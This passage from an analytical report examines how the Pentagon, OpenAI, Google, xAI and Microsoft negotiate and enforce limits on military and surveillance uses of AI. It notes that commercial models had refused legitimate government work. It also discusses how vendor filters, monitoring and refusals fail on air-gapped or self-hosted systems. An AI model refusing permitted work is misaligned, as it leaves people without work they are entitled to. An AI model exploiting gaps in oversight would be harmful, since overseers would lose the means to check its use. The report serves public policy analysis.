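Anthropic's first argument is about reliability. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A manufacturer that knows its crane can lift ten tonnes is right to refuse to certify it for fifteen, even if the customer insists and the law permits it. The department also tests models, so it could in principle check Anthropic's claim. Such a limit should also be temporary, because a later model might be reliable enough.

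Amodei's case for the limit on surveillance depends less on performance. He did say that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his main reason was that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A better model would make that problem worse, so the objection would remain. This is an argument about what the law ought to be, and a developer has no special authority on that subject, though it may know earlier than legislators what has become possible. Anthropic is entitled to refuse on grounds of conscience, as it did in its statement, but it is less persuasive when it presents that refusal as a technical judgement.

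The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in either of the barred uses, mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If mass surveillance is always illegal, an "any lawful use" clause already excludes it, and the department would have lost nothing by accepting Anthropic's wording. The wording matters only if some lawful activity would count as mass surveillance under the contract, and then the two sides would disagree about who interprets the phrase. The same is true of how much human involvement a weapon needs. The disagreement was therefore mostly about who decides borderline cases, including ones that had not yet arisen.

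A department's freedom to decide what it needs conflicts with a vendor's freedom to decide what it will sell only when one side would find it difficult to leave. If a vendor that refuses a term loses only the contract, it can still hold to its usage policy. If it also risks a public label as a security threat and, by Anthropic's estimate, billions of dollars in revenue, few vendors will keep a limit that the customer dislikes. The rulings leave both outcomes possible until the appeals end.

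### Making models replaceable

Michael's lesson from the dispute was that the military should have several models available. Relying solely on one had been a mistake whoever made it, he told Vincent, because the leading developer changes from month to month and a force tied to one company may be stuck with a model that has fallen behind. Contracts can also reduce this dependence. In August 2025 the department published guidance for officials who buy AI systems. Under it, contractors should grant the intellectual property rights the department needs to modify and upgrade those systems "with or without their participation", according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Such rights are easier to obtain for custom software than for a general-purpose model, since a developer is unlikely to let a customer rework its main commercial product.

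For most systems, replaceability means being able to swap one vendor's model for another's. The application should send its requests through a common interface, so that programmers do not have to rewrite it for each vendor. The customer should keep its instructions, documents and records outside the vendor's product. It also needs test cases with known answers for each task, to run on any replacement model before switching.

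The last requirement is the most demanding. A pay office can take 500 old cases that staff have resolved, run them through the new model and count the mistakes. A targeting cell has fewer cases where the right answer is known for certain, and a mistake that appears once in a thousand attempts may matter a great deal. Two models with the same average score can also fail on different cases, so analysts who have learned when to doubt the old model have to relearn this for the new one.

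The removal of Claude is some evidence that replacement is feasible. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 180 days counted from the March order ended on 1 September, so the move was running slightly late. He said the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", so one of the most consequential uses changed models early, during or soon after the most intense bombing of Iran. He also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. Michael was a party to the dispute and gave no error rates for either model, so his remarks are better evidence of how quickly the models were replaced than of how well the replacements work.

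Replaceable models would have made the dispute less damaging. A department that can change vendors in a week has little reason to threaten one with the Defense Production Act, and a vendor can refuse a use without leaving troops with no model. But easy switching also weakens any limit that a single vendor sets, because the customer can move the prohibited task to a vendor that allows it. The pay office would still have had to give up Claude, because the March order covered the vendor's products on every network, but it would have found a substitute sooner.

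## What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI, Google and xAI each let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, the term that Anthropic refused. OpenAI and Google say they still oppose mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human control. Only one of the publicly known limits, OpenAI's on domestic surveillance, seems to go clearly beyond existing law. None of them stops a model from nominating a target for a commander to approve.

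### From general bans to contracts

Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses. After its staff protested against Project Maven, Google promised in 2018 to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance, but it dropped that promise in 2025, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts. In its 2025 revision, Google cited global competition in AI and called on companies and governments to cooperate on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

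Neither old policy suited a general-purpose model used by an armed force. OpenAI's ban would have kept ChatGPT from being used for payroll as well as for targeting. Google had ruled out technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, but Gemini's principal purpose is hard to identify when most of its military users are writing memos.

In July 2025 the CDAO announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Each contract covers prototypes for logistics, intelligence and "warfighting", so each vendor had a single agreement for office and combat work from the start. Under the contracts, the department may also give the companies test datasets and briefings on its missions, and the companies advise on its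 AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their next models.

xAI was the first of the three companies to reach an agreement on classified networks, in February 2026. OpenAI reportedly reached its own on 27 February, the day Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Google followed in late April. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to Hegseth that the department had told Congress little about the terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026).

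### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI published some of its contract the day after the deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract's prohibitions are narrower than this list. It permits "all lawful purposes", but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It bars the model from making other high-stakes decisions only if the same rules require a person to approve them.

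This clause has no effect where no rule requires human control. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can rewrite that directive, and Warren points out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* notes that Altman's first public commitment on the use of force "hews closely to existing Pentagon policy".

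OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the old standards would still apply if the government relaxed them. That would add to existing law, but the published text only partly supports the claim. The sentence about testing autonomous systems cites the directive with its date, January 2023, while the sentence about human control mentions law and policy without a date.

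The limit on surveillance is stronger. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed within days to add protections, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The new wording rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data the department has bought. Warren writes that the department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets of this kind, so this part of the contract could forbid something that current law allows. Because the ban covers only "deliberate" surveillance, analysts could still collect information about Americans while looking for something else. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

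OpenAI also cites a technical safeguard. It supplies the model only through a cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in or near the equipment they control), and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on such a device. The restriction prevents a drone from carrying ChatGPT on board, but it hardly affects target nomination, which staff do at a headquarters over a network. A model in the cloud could also, in principle, send instructions to a weapon for as long as the connection held.

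### Google's wording

Google has not published its contract, and most of what is known comes from The Information, a technology news site that cited a person familiar with the deal. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the main limit, which is that Google's models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, expressly including "target selection", "without appropriate human oversight and control".

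Google's clause covers more of the targeting process than OpenAI's because it names target selection, but it probably has less legal force. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argues that the wording only means such uses would be unwelcome, so the department would not breach the contract by going ahead. A separate clause denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The first clause is also ambiguous because its closing words on supervision may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case it would allow mass surveillance with suitable supervision.

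"Appropriate" oversight is also undefined. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center says it need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" to give the operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think. Google's reported wording does not guarantee even five seconds, which would be a very low standard for reviewing a target.

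Google says it remains committed to a "consensus" against the two uses without appropriate human oversight. According to EconoTimes, it told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles. Such a review can stop Google from signing a bad contract, but it has little effect on how analysts later use the model.

### What is known of xAI's terms

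Axios reported in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and a defence official confirmed the agreement to Axios. No further limit is publicly known. In July, Warren asked Hegseth how xAI's February wording differed from the terms Hegseth announced in May. xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contracts.

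The Intercept found a fully redacted section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment, but nothing similar in the documents for Google or xAI. This is weak evidence that Google and xAI have no such section, because the government has not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

### Office terms and classified terms

OpenAI's public limits are more detailed for classified operations than for office work. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the company's announcement of ChatGPT for the GenAI.mil portal, describes the built-in safeguards as "supporting all lawful uses" and does not mention red lines. OpenAI published its red lines with the classified deal less than three weeks later. Joe Larson, who runs OpenAI's government sales, has since told Tucker that the portal version comes with "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes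 decisions".

OpenAI's rules for commercial customers are in one respect stricter than its classified contract. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI says it has long prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as national security "without appropriate human review" (OpenAI, 2026). That rule applies whether or not any law requires a review, whereas the classified contract requires human approval only where some other rule already does.

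According to The Decoder, Google describes its April contract as an extension of a November 2025 agreement. Neither Google nor xAI has published separate terms for the office portal. Hegseth's January order put the same "any lawful use" clause into every contract, so a pay office and a targeting cell are more likely to differ in their filters, hosting and staff than in their permitted uses.

The table applies the vendors' published or reported terms to the three sample tasks. It also includes an attack without human approval, because the terms differ most on that.

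| Task | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a soldier's pay | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forecasting munitions demand | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nominating a target for a commander to approve | Allowed by the published clauses; the oversight section is secret | Allowed if oversight is "appropriate" | Apparently allowed; other terms unknown |
| Selecting and attacking a target with no human approval | Barred only where law or policy requires human control | Discouraged, but Google has no veto | Unknown beyond "all lawful use" |

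All three sets of terms allow the munitions forecast, whether a budget office wants it for the next five years or a headquarters wants it for Thursday's strikes. Pay administration could raise a problem if an office let ChatGPT stop soldiers' allowances without a clerk reviewing the cases. That might well cross OpenAI's red line on automated decisions, but the contract would forbid it only if a regulation required a clerk's approval.

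### How a vendor can enforce a limit

To enforce a limit, a vendor has to detect violations and be able to act on them. Both are harder on a classified network, and harder still when users reach the model through another company's product.

Contract terms still bind the department on a secret network, but the vendor may never learn of a breach. In an open letter against the April deal, more than 600 Google employees argued that the company's own representatives cannot know how its technology is used under classified contracts. When a contractor resells the model, the vendor's terms apply to the user only if the contractor has agreed to pass them on. Palantir had accepted Anthropic's limits for Maven. Vincent reported in September that ChatGPT and Grok are now available to Maven's users. OpenAI's and xAI's terms with Palantir are not public.

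Refusals that a developer trains into a model survive best, because they are in the weights and stay with the model wherever it is deployed. But they are crude, because an analyst's request to rank five vehicles by the threat they pose reads the same whether a commander will study the ranking or a weapon will act on it at once. A model trained to refuse all such requests would be useless for ordinary nomination, which every vendor's terms seem to permit.

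The Pentagon has asked OpenAI for fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated OpenAI contract with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the clause and that the department removed it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. None of the released documents is marked as a draft. The Intercept, which published the article, is suing OpenAI over copyright, so both have a stake in the dispute. Even on OpenAI's account, the department made the request, though it may have had an innocent reason, since civilian officials had already found that a commercial model could refuse legitimate work.

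Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. OpenAI calls its set of technical safeguards a "safety stack" and says it keeps "full discretion" over that stack. It plans to run and update the filters itself. Google agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request, according to The Decoder. On a classified network, filters keep up with new kinds of misuse only if the vendor can deliver updates. The filters still work if a contractor's product sends each request through the vendor's service, but a contractor that hosts its own copy of the model may leave them out.

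Monitoring, or examining records of use over time, can reveal a pattern that no single request would show, such as an office looking up thousands of named Americans one by one. OpenAI says its cloud arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which presumably requires people with security clearances to read the records. EconoTimes reports that Google has offered Gemini since 2025 on equipment that can be "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks. On air-gapped equipment, the vendor cannot monitor use unless the customer sends it the records. If the model runs inside Maven, even a complete log of requests would not show whether an officer accepted the answer or what happened next.

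OpenAI is also placing staff with security clearances with the military. Its February amendment says its engineers may work in "warfighting support settings" to help government employees set up and use the system. These settings include combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. OpenAI says safety researchers with clearances will also be "in the loop", but it has not explained whether they can block anything. Cleared staff can see more than a remote vendor can. But an engineer whose success depends on making the system useful is not well suited to inspecting how it is used, and one who noticed a breach might not be allowed to describe it to executives who lack a clearance.

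A vendor's last resort is to suspend service. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. A vendor may be able to switch off a service it runs in its own cloud, but a copy on the customer's isolated machines would keep working. Ending the contract could also disrupt office work, as the ban on Claude did. The September appeals ruling against Anthropic has made suspension riskier. The court defined a supply-chain risk broadly, and a company that shut down a targeting system during a war would fit that definition much better than Anthropic did.

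### Whether cooperation brings influence

Before these disputes, Bowne (2023), a military lawyer, examined in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* why such companies work with the Pentagon or stay away. He surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size, age, location and defence experience, then interviewed some of them to explain the answers. He found that the industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Firms wanted contracts that were quick to award, negotiable and easy to revise during the work, and they disliked fixed requirements and regulations they did not know from the commercial market.

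Bowne's findings help to explain why companies accept difficult terms, but they also show a drawback of the January order, which took one important subject out of the negotiation. He recommended that the department work with industry, universities and allies on an ethical framework for AI. He finished the thesis in February 2023, before most of the companies discussed here had military contracts for their language models, so his respondents were describing a rather different market.

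OpenAI argues that it can influence the government by cooperating with it. It says that it asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and to settle with Anthropic, and that it will join a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and officials. In a later statement, OpenAI also promised to help the institutions that oversee national security keep up with AI. The surveillance clause is the best evidence for this view, because a supplier asked for stronger wording and got it. If OpenAI's account of the "minimal refusal rates" clause is right, that clause is a second success for this approach.

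However, the surveillance clause followed a public backlash, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from OpenAI being a partner and how much from critics embarrassing both sides. OpenAI gained very little on weapons in the wording it published.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, wrote in Transformer that he drew up 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. Google signed the contract without them, and Turner resigned. Staff protests had worked in 2018, but Fortune (2026) reported that Google's leaders "dug in" this time. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, resigned in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight of military and classified uses was not meaningful or sufficient.

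Critics argue that a limit which only repeats current law adds nothing, since the department must obey the law anyway. Warren goes further, arguing that an "all lawful use" standard could allow civilian harm and violations of civil liberties. The first argument is slightly too strong. If a company writes a legal duty into a contract and the customer ignores it, the company has a reason to terminate that it would not otherwise have. If the contract also fixes the law as it stood on a certain date, the company gains some protection against later changes. But both advantages depend on the company finding out about a breach, and neither restricts uses that the law already permits, which were the subject of Anthropic's dispute.

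Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked at OpenAI, told The Intercept that asking AI companies to forecast the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and called for independent assessments. The companies should still be consulted because they know their models best. But a vendor hoping to sell the next version has a reason to focus on distant dangers and say less about how often the current one makes errors, such as mislabelling a truck.

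A vendor can also influence military use by declining particular projects. On the day Google confirmed its classified deal, Bloomberg reported that the company had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, according to The Next Web. The withdrawal kept Google's staff from building that system but did not limit what the Pentagon could do with the Gemini models Google had just agreed to supply.

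## Microsoft and the Israeli military: cutting off one unit and keeping the customer

Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI services to dozens of units in the Israeli military. Journalists reported that one intelligence unit was storing millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of that unit's services but kept supplying the rest of the military. In the Anthropic dispute, by contrast, the customer dropped the vendor entirely.

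### What the military bought

Azure is Microsoft's commercial cloud, through which customers rent storage, computing power and ready-made AI services. In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* gave the first detailed account of the military's use of Azure, drawing on commercial records from Israel's Defense Ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Azure's customers included the Military Advocate General's Corps, which prosecutes Palestinians and soldiers who break the law. They also included Sapir, which maintains computer systems for military intelligence, and Ofek, an air force unit that manages databases of possible targets for air strikes.

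The records show what units bought but not how they used it. Ofek's staff presumably write emails and keep rosters too, so its purchases do not prove that it used Azure for targeting.

Translation made up about half of the ministry's average monthly use of Azure's AI services in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 made up about a quarter. The ministry also bought tools for turning speech into text and for analysing documents. All of these have office uses, but intelligence officers also need to translate and search documents. About a third of the purchases were for isolated, or air-gapped, systems. +972 Magazine takes this as a sign of operational use, which is a reasonable guess, though a classified forecast of munitions stocks would also need an isolated network.

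By March 2024 the military's monthly use of Azure's AI services was 64 times what it had been in the month before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, according to the leaked records. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, put the increase by the same month at nearly 200 times. The two investigations used different baselines and may have counted different services. Both multiples start from a low base, since the military had begun buying GPT-4 only in August 2023. Its use of cloud storage grew far less, by 60 per cent between the four months before the war and the war's first six months.

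### The archive of phone calls

The investigation that led to the cut-off appeared on 6 August 2025, in The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* and +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. It concerned Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, roughly equivalent to the American NSA. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft files and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

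According to the files, Unit 8200 planned to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. In July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. The reporters converted this figure to 200 million hours of audio, but the files do not show how much of the data was audio or how much belonged to the unit.

Unit 8200 sources said the unit had previously been able to record only people it had already identified as suspects. With Azure, it could keep the whole population's calls, usually for about a month, and go back to listen to those of anyone who later became of interest. Some said the system had prevented attacks on Israelis. Others said officers searched the calls for a pretext when they wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good reason.

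The two sides dispute how much Microsoft knew. According to an internal record of a 2021 meeting, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested starting with certain workloads and moving gradually "towards the 70% mark". Microsoft replied that Nadella attended for ten minutes, that nobody discussed the content of the data, and that the company had not built or advised on a surveillance system. The files show that its engineers were in daily contact with the unit about security for the new storage, and suggest that they expected it to hold raw intelligence, including audio. Engineers can secure audio files without knowing whose voices are on them, so the files do not settle what headquarters knew.

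The Israeli military first said that its work with companies rested on "legally supervised agreements". After publication, it added that Microsoft had never worked with the military on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own statements that it sells cloud and AI services to the Defense Ministry.

### The link to air strikes

An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues how material in Azure could reach a targeting system. The military uses Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. An officer can then search the text, for instance for people giving each other directions, and check the results against the military's own targeting systems to find a location. On this account, Microsoft could truthfully say that it had supplied no targeting software, even if its translation service had helped to nominate a target.

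Three Unit 8200 sources told The Guardian that the archive had helped prepare air strikes. One said that before an attack on a person in a crowded area, officers would examine calls made by people nearby. The source did not say whether the officers were looking for civilians to avoid or for more suspects.

The evidence for these claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Documents | Named people | Anonymous sources |
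|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of cloud and AI services rose sharply | Ministry records and internal Microsoft data | Col. Racheli Dembinsky, the military's senior computing officer, in a public lecture | Officials and officers |
| Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of military data in the Netherlands | Leaked Microsoft files | None | None needed |
| The data included millions of intercepted calls | Files mention raw intelligence and audio | None | Unit 8200 officers |
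| Officers used the calls to plan air strikes | None | None | Three Unit 8200 sources, and the officer who spoke to Mednick and colleagues |

Both investigations withheld names, so the officer in the last row may be one of the three. The link to targeting is credible because people with direct knowledge described it in some detail, but their accounts are the only evidence for it.

Translation errors could matter as much as the volume of data. One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although the military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check the translations. He did not say whose software was at fault. An analyst cannot ask someone whose phone he is tapping to clarify a bad translation, as a clerk could ask a supplier about an invoice.

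The Israeli military told Mednick and colleagues that its AI tools produce more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that analysts and senior officers examine each target independently. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military, which obtained OpenAI's models through Azure. A senior Microsoft source said the company had told Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. If so, Microsoft had set a limit on targeting but had little means of checking whether the military observed it.

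### A first review that found nothing

On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) published the result of its first review in an unsigned statement. Fortune described the statement as apparently the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. Microsoft's staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms.

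Microsoft said the ministry was an ordinary commercial customer, bound by the same acceptable-use policy and AI code of conduct as everyone else. These require customers to maintain human oversight and control access, and forbid uses that inflict harm on people or affect them in ways that are illegal. Taken literally, a ban on inflicting harm would rule out most of what an armed force does in combat, and it is hard to see how a vendor could sell AI to a targeting unit under it. The terms suit an army's administrative work, such as payroll, much better than its operations.

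Microsoft also said in the statement that it could not see software running on customers' own servers and devices, or the Israeli government's cloud operations with other providers, so the review covered neither. If the military ran its air-gapped systems on its own machines, the review missed a large part of the military's AI use. The finding of "no evidence" therefore meant fairly little, and Microsoft came close to admitting this.

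### The second review and the cut-off

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate a more specific allegation in the Guardian's report. Covington examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. It did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content in this kind of inquiry.

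Such records can still show how much storage each account uses, in which data centre, and which AI services it has consumed, because a cloud company needs this information to bill its customers. They would not show whether the files held phone calls or satellite images. The reporters' sources supplied that information. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that these sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

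Smith announced on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and that Microsoft had therefore disabled some subscriptions and services. He did not say that the company had confirmed that intercepted calls were stored there. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, the Guardian reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms.

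Microsoft based the decision on a different rule from the one central to the first review. It said that its standard terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. A customer breaks that rule by storing a population's phone calls, whatever it does with them later. To prove that Azure had helped to harm someone, investigators would have had to trace a particular call through translation, a search and a targeting system to a strike, and Microsoft could not see most of those steps. Microsoft has not withdrawn its earlier finding on targeting.

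Most of the business continued. Microsoft said in its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), that it still provided the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. It also continued its work on Israel's cybersecurity. Israel Hayom (2025) noted that Unit 8200 had lost access to Microsoft's large-scale data processing and AI analysis, while Microsoft remained a key supplier to the military.

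### What made a partial cut-off possible

The Israeli military used Azure through separate accounts. Internal Microsoft data showed several subscriptions tied to Unit 8200, according to an Associated Press report carried by Manila Bulletin (2025), and Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reported that the block applied to several Defense Ministry accounts. Microsoft could disable those accounts and leave the military prosecutors' account running. If the army had paid its soldiers through Azure, their pay would have continued too. The Pentagon's order against Anthropic made no such distinction, though the department also had separate networks and contracts.

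However, accounts are usually set up by unit rather than by use. If another unit had done the same work under its own subscription, the cut-off would not have affected it. If a whole headquarters had shared one account, Microsoft would have had to stop all of its uses or none of them.

Microsoft also ran the servers, so it could switch the services off. Its written rule against mass surveillance predated the dispute and applied to every customer, so it could more easily present the decision as enforcement rather than a judgement on the war. But the rule had been in place throughout the roughly three years that the archive reportedly existed, and Microsoft acted only after a newspaper reported on it. That reporting relied on intelligence officers, and vendors can't count on such sources coming forward.

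Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025) that companies like Microsoft can be a useful check on state surveillance, since courts tend to defer to governments on national security and agencies are poor at restraining themselves. He also asks how far a vendor should go in restricting a customer. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance programme itself, and not just to hosting it, should it also worry about the Word documents and Excel sheets that the same officers use?

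One answer is to look at how much the product contributes. The unit reportedly went to Microsoft because its own servers could not hold an entire population's calls, so the programme depended on Azure in a way it did not depend on Word. This test works better for storage than for a general-purpose model. A translation service may be essential to an intelligence analyst but only convenient for a clerk, and the vendor's records would show the same service for both.

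### Where the data went

Cutting off the services did not delete the recordings. The unit had stored up to 8,000 terabytes of them in the Netherlands and hastily moved them after the August report, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment. Microsoft's final report mentions public reports of a planned move to a competitor but does not confirm them.

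The unit had plenty of warning, because Microsoft had announced the second review publicly and seven weeks passed between the Guardian's article and Smith's announcement. Berger recounts that unnamed military officials told Israeli newspapers they had backed up the data beforehand and that the military had suffered "no damage" to its operational capabilities, though they had an obvious reason to say so. The unit probably lost some time and money rebuilding its tools elsewhere, but nobody has shown that the surveillance stopped.

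A vendor could give less notice by freezing an account on the day a serious allegation appears. That would preserve the evidence, but it would punish the customer before anyone had checked the facts, and a mistaken freeze could cut off a hospital or an air defence system. Microsoft investigated first and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. This was fairer to the customer, but it allowed the data to be moved elsewhere.

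The restrictions may also have had an unintended effect. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that they were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack. He asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors want to use against him.

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon hold Israel's main government cloud contract, Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal signed in 2021. They supply cloud and AI services to Israeli ministries and security bodies, and Mednick and colleagues report that the military is among the users. Microsoft bid for Nimbus and lost, but it kept selling to the Defense Ministry under its ordinary commercial terms, so it was free to enforce those terms.

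A customer that fears losing a service can ask its vendors to give up the right to suspend it. A vendor that agreed could still set rules for how the customer uses the service, but would lose its main penalty for breaking them. Neither Mednick and colleagues nor +972 Magazine say in their accounts of Nimbus whether Google or Amazon made such a promise.

In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany might lead to court orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel, according to documents that +972 Magazine obtained. Microsoft later restricted service to one unit on its own initiative.

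Before Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, three of the unit's members had told +972 Magazine that military intelligence was already buying storage and AI services from Amazon as well. It is not clear whether those purchases fall under Nimbus, or whether Amazon would object to the archive as Microsoft did.

### Since the cut-off

Rights groups welcomed the decision but asked Microsoft to go further. Human Rights Watch (2025) and five partner organisations wrote to the company the day after Smith's announcement and raised concerns about the use of AI in targeting as well as surveillance. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well Microsoft checks for human rights risks, according to The National (2026). In May 2026, EFF, a digital rights group, joined four other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses.

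The five-page final report of June 2026 says that Covington's factual findings "remain the same" and adds little to them. It does not name Unit 8200 or state how much data the disabled accounts held. Most of it concerns procedure. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change, more guidance for employees, and a way for them to report misuse anonymously.

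Microsoft is also reviewing how it handles employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) cites sources who said the inquiry had examined whether some staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the Israeli military. Senior managers worried that some of these staff had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left around the same time, and local media linked the departure to breaches of the company's code of ethics. The final report does not mention the departure.

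OpenAI's plan to place cleared staff with the American military carries a similar risk, because the people best placed to notice a breach may sympathise with the customer.

KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that campaigners were still demanding in August 2026 that Microsoft end its ties with the Israeli military. In December a coalition of legal groups sent the company a second warning that its contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). Zazoom's *Microsoft agevola la sorveglianza di Israele sui palestinesi* (2026) reports that two organisations also asked the Dutch privacy regulator to investigate. A regulator might be able to demand records Microsoft has chosen not to publish, though the recordings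 themselves have reportedly left the Netherlands.

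## What tests of these models cover and what they leave out

A test of an AI system provides evidence about the tasks, users and conditions it included, which are called its evaluation scope. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The Pentagon could have checked that claim only with a test that resembled that use.

### Four things one can test

A tester can start with the model alone by sending it a fixed set of questions and marking the answers. This is cheap and easy to repeat when a new version comes out.

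Users usually reach a model through an application that adds instructions, documents, a search tool and links to other software, and each of these can change the answer. A model that handles housing allowances correctly may still give a sergeant the wrong figure because the application retrieved last year's rates. For this reason, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, recommend testing each configured system independently.

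A test of the person and the application together measures the work the office sends out. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of cases wrong. A clerk who catches eight in ten of those mistakes reduces the error rate to 2 per cent, while one who catches two in ten reduces it only to 8 per cent, assuming neither introduces new errors. In this example, replacing the careless check with the good one would reduce the final error rate more than halving the model's error rate would.

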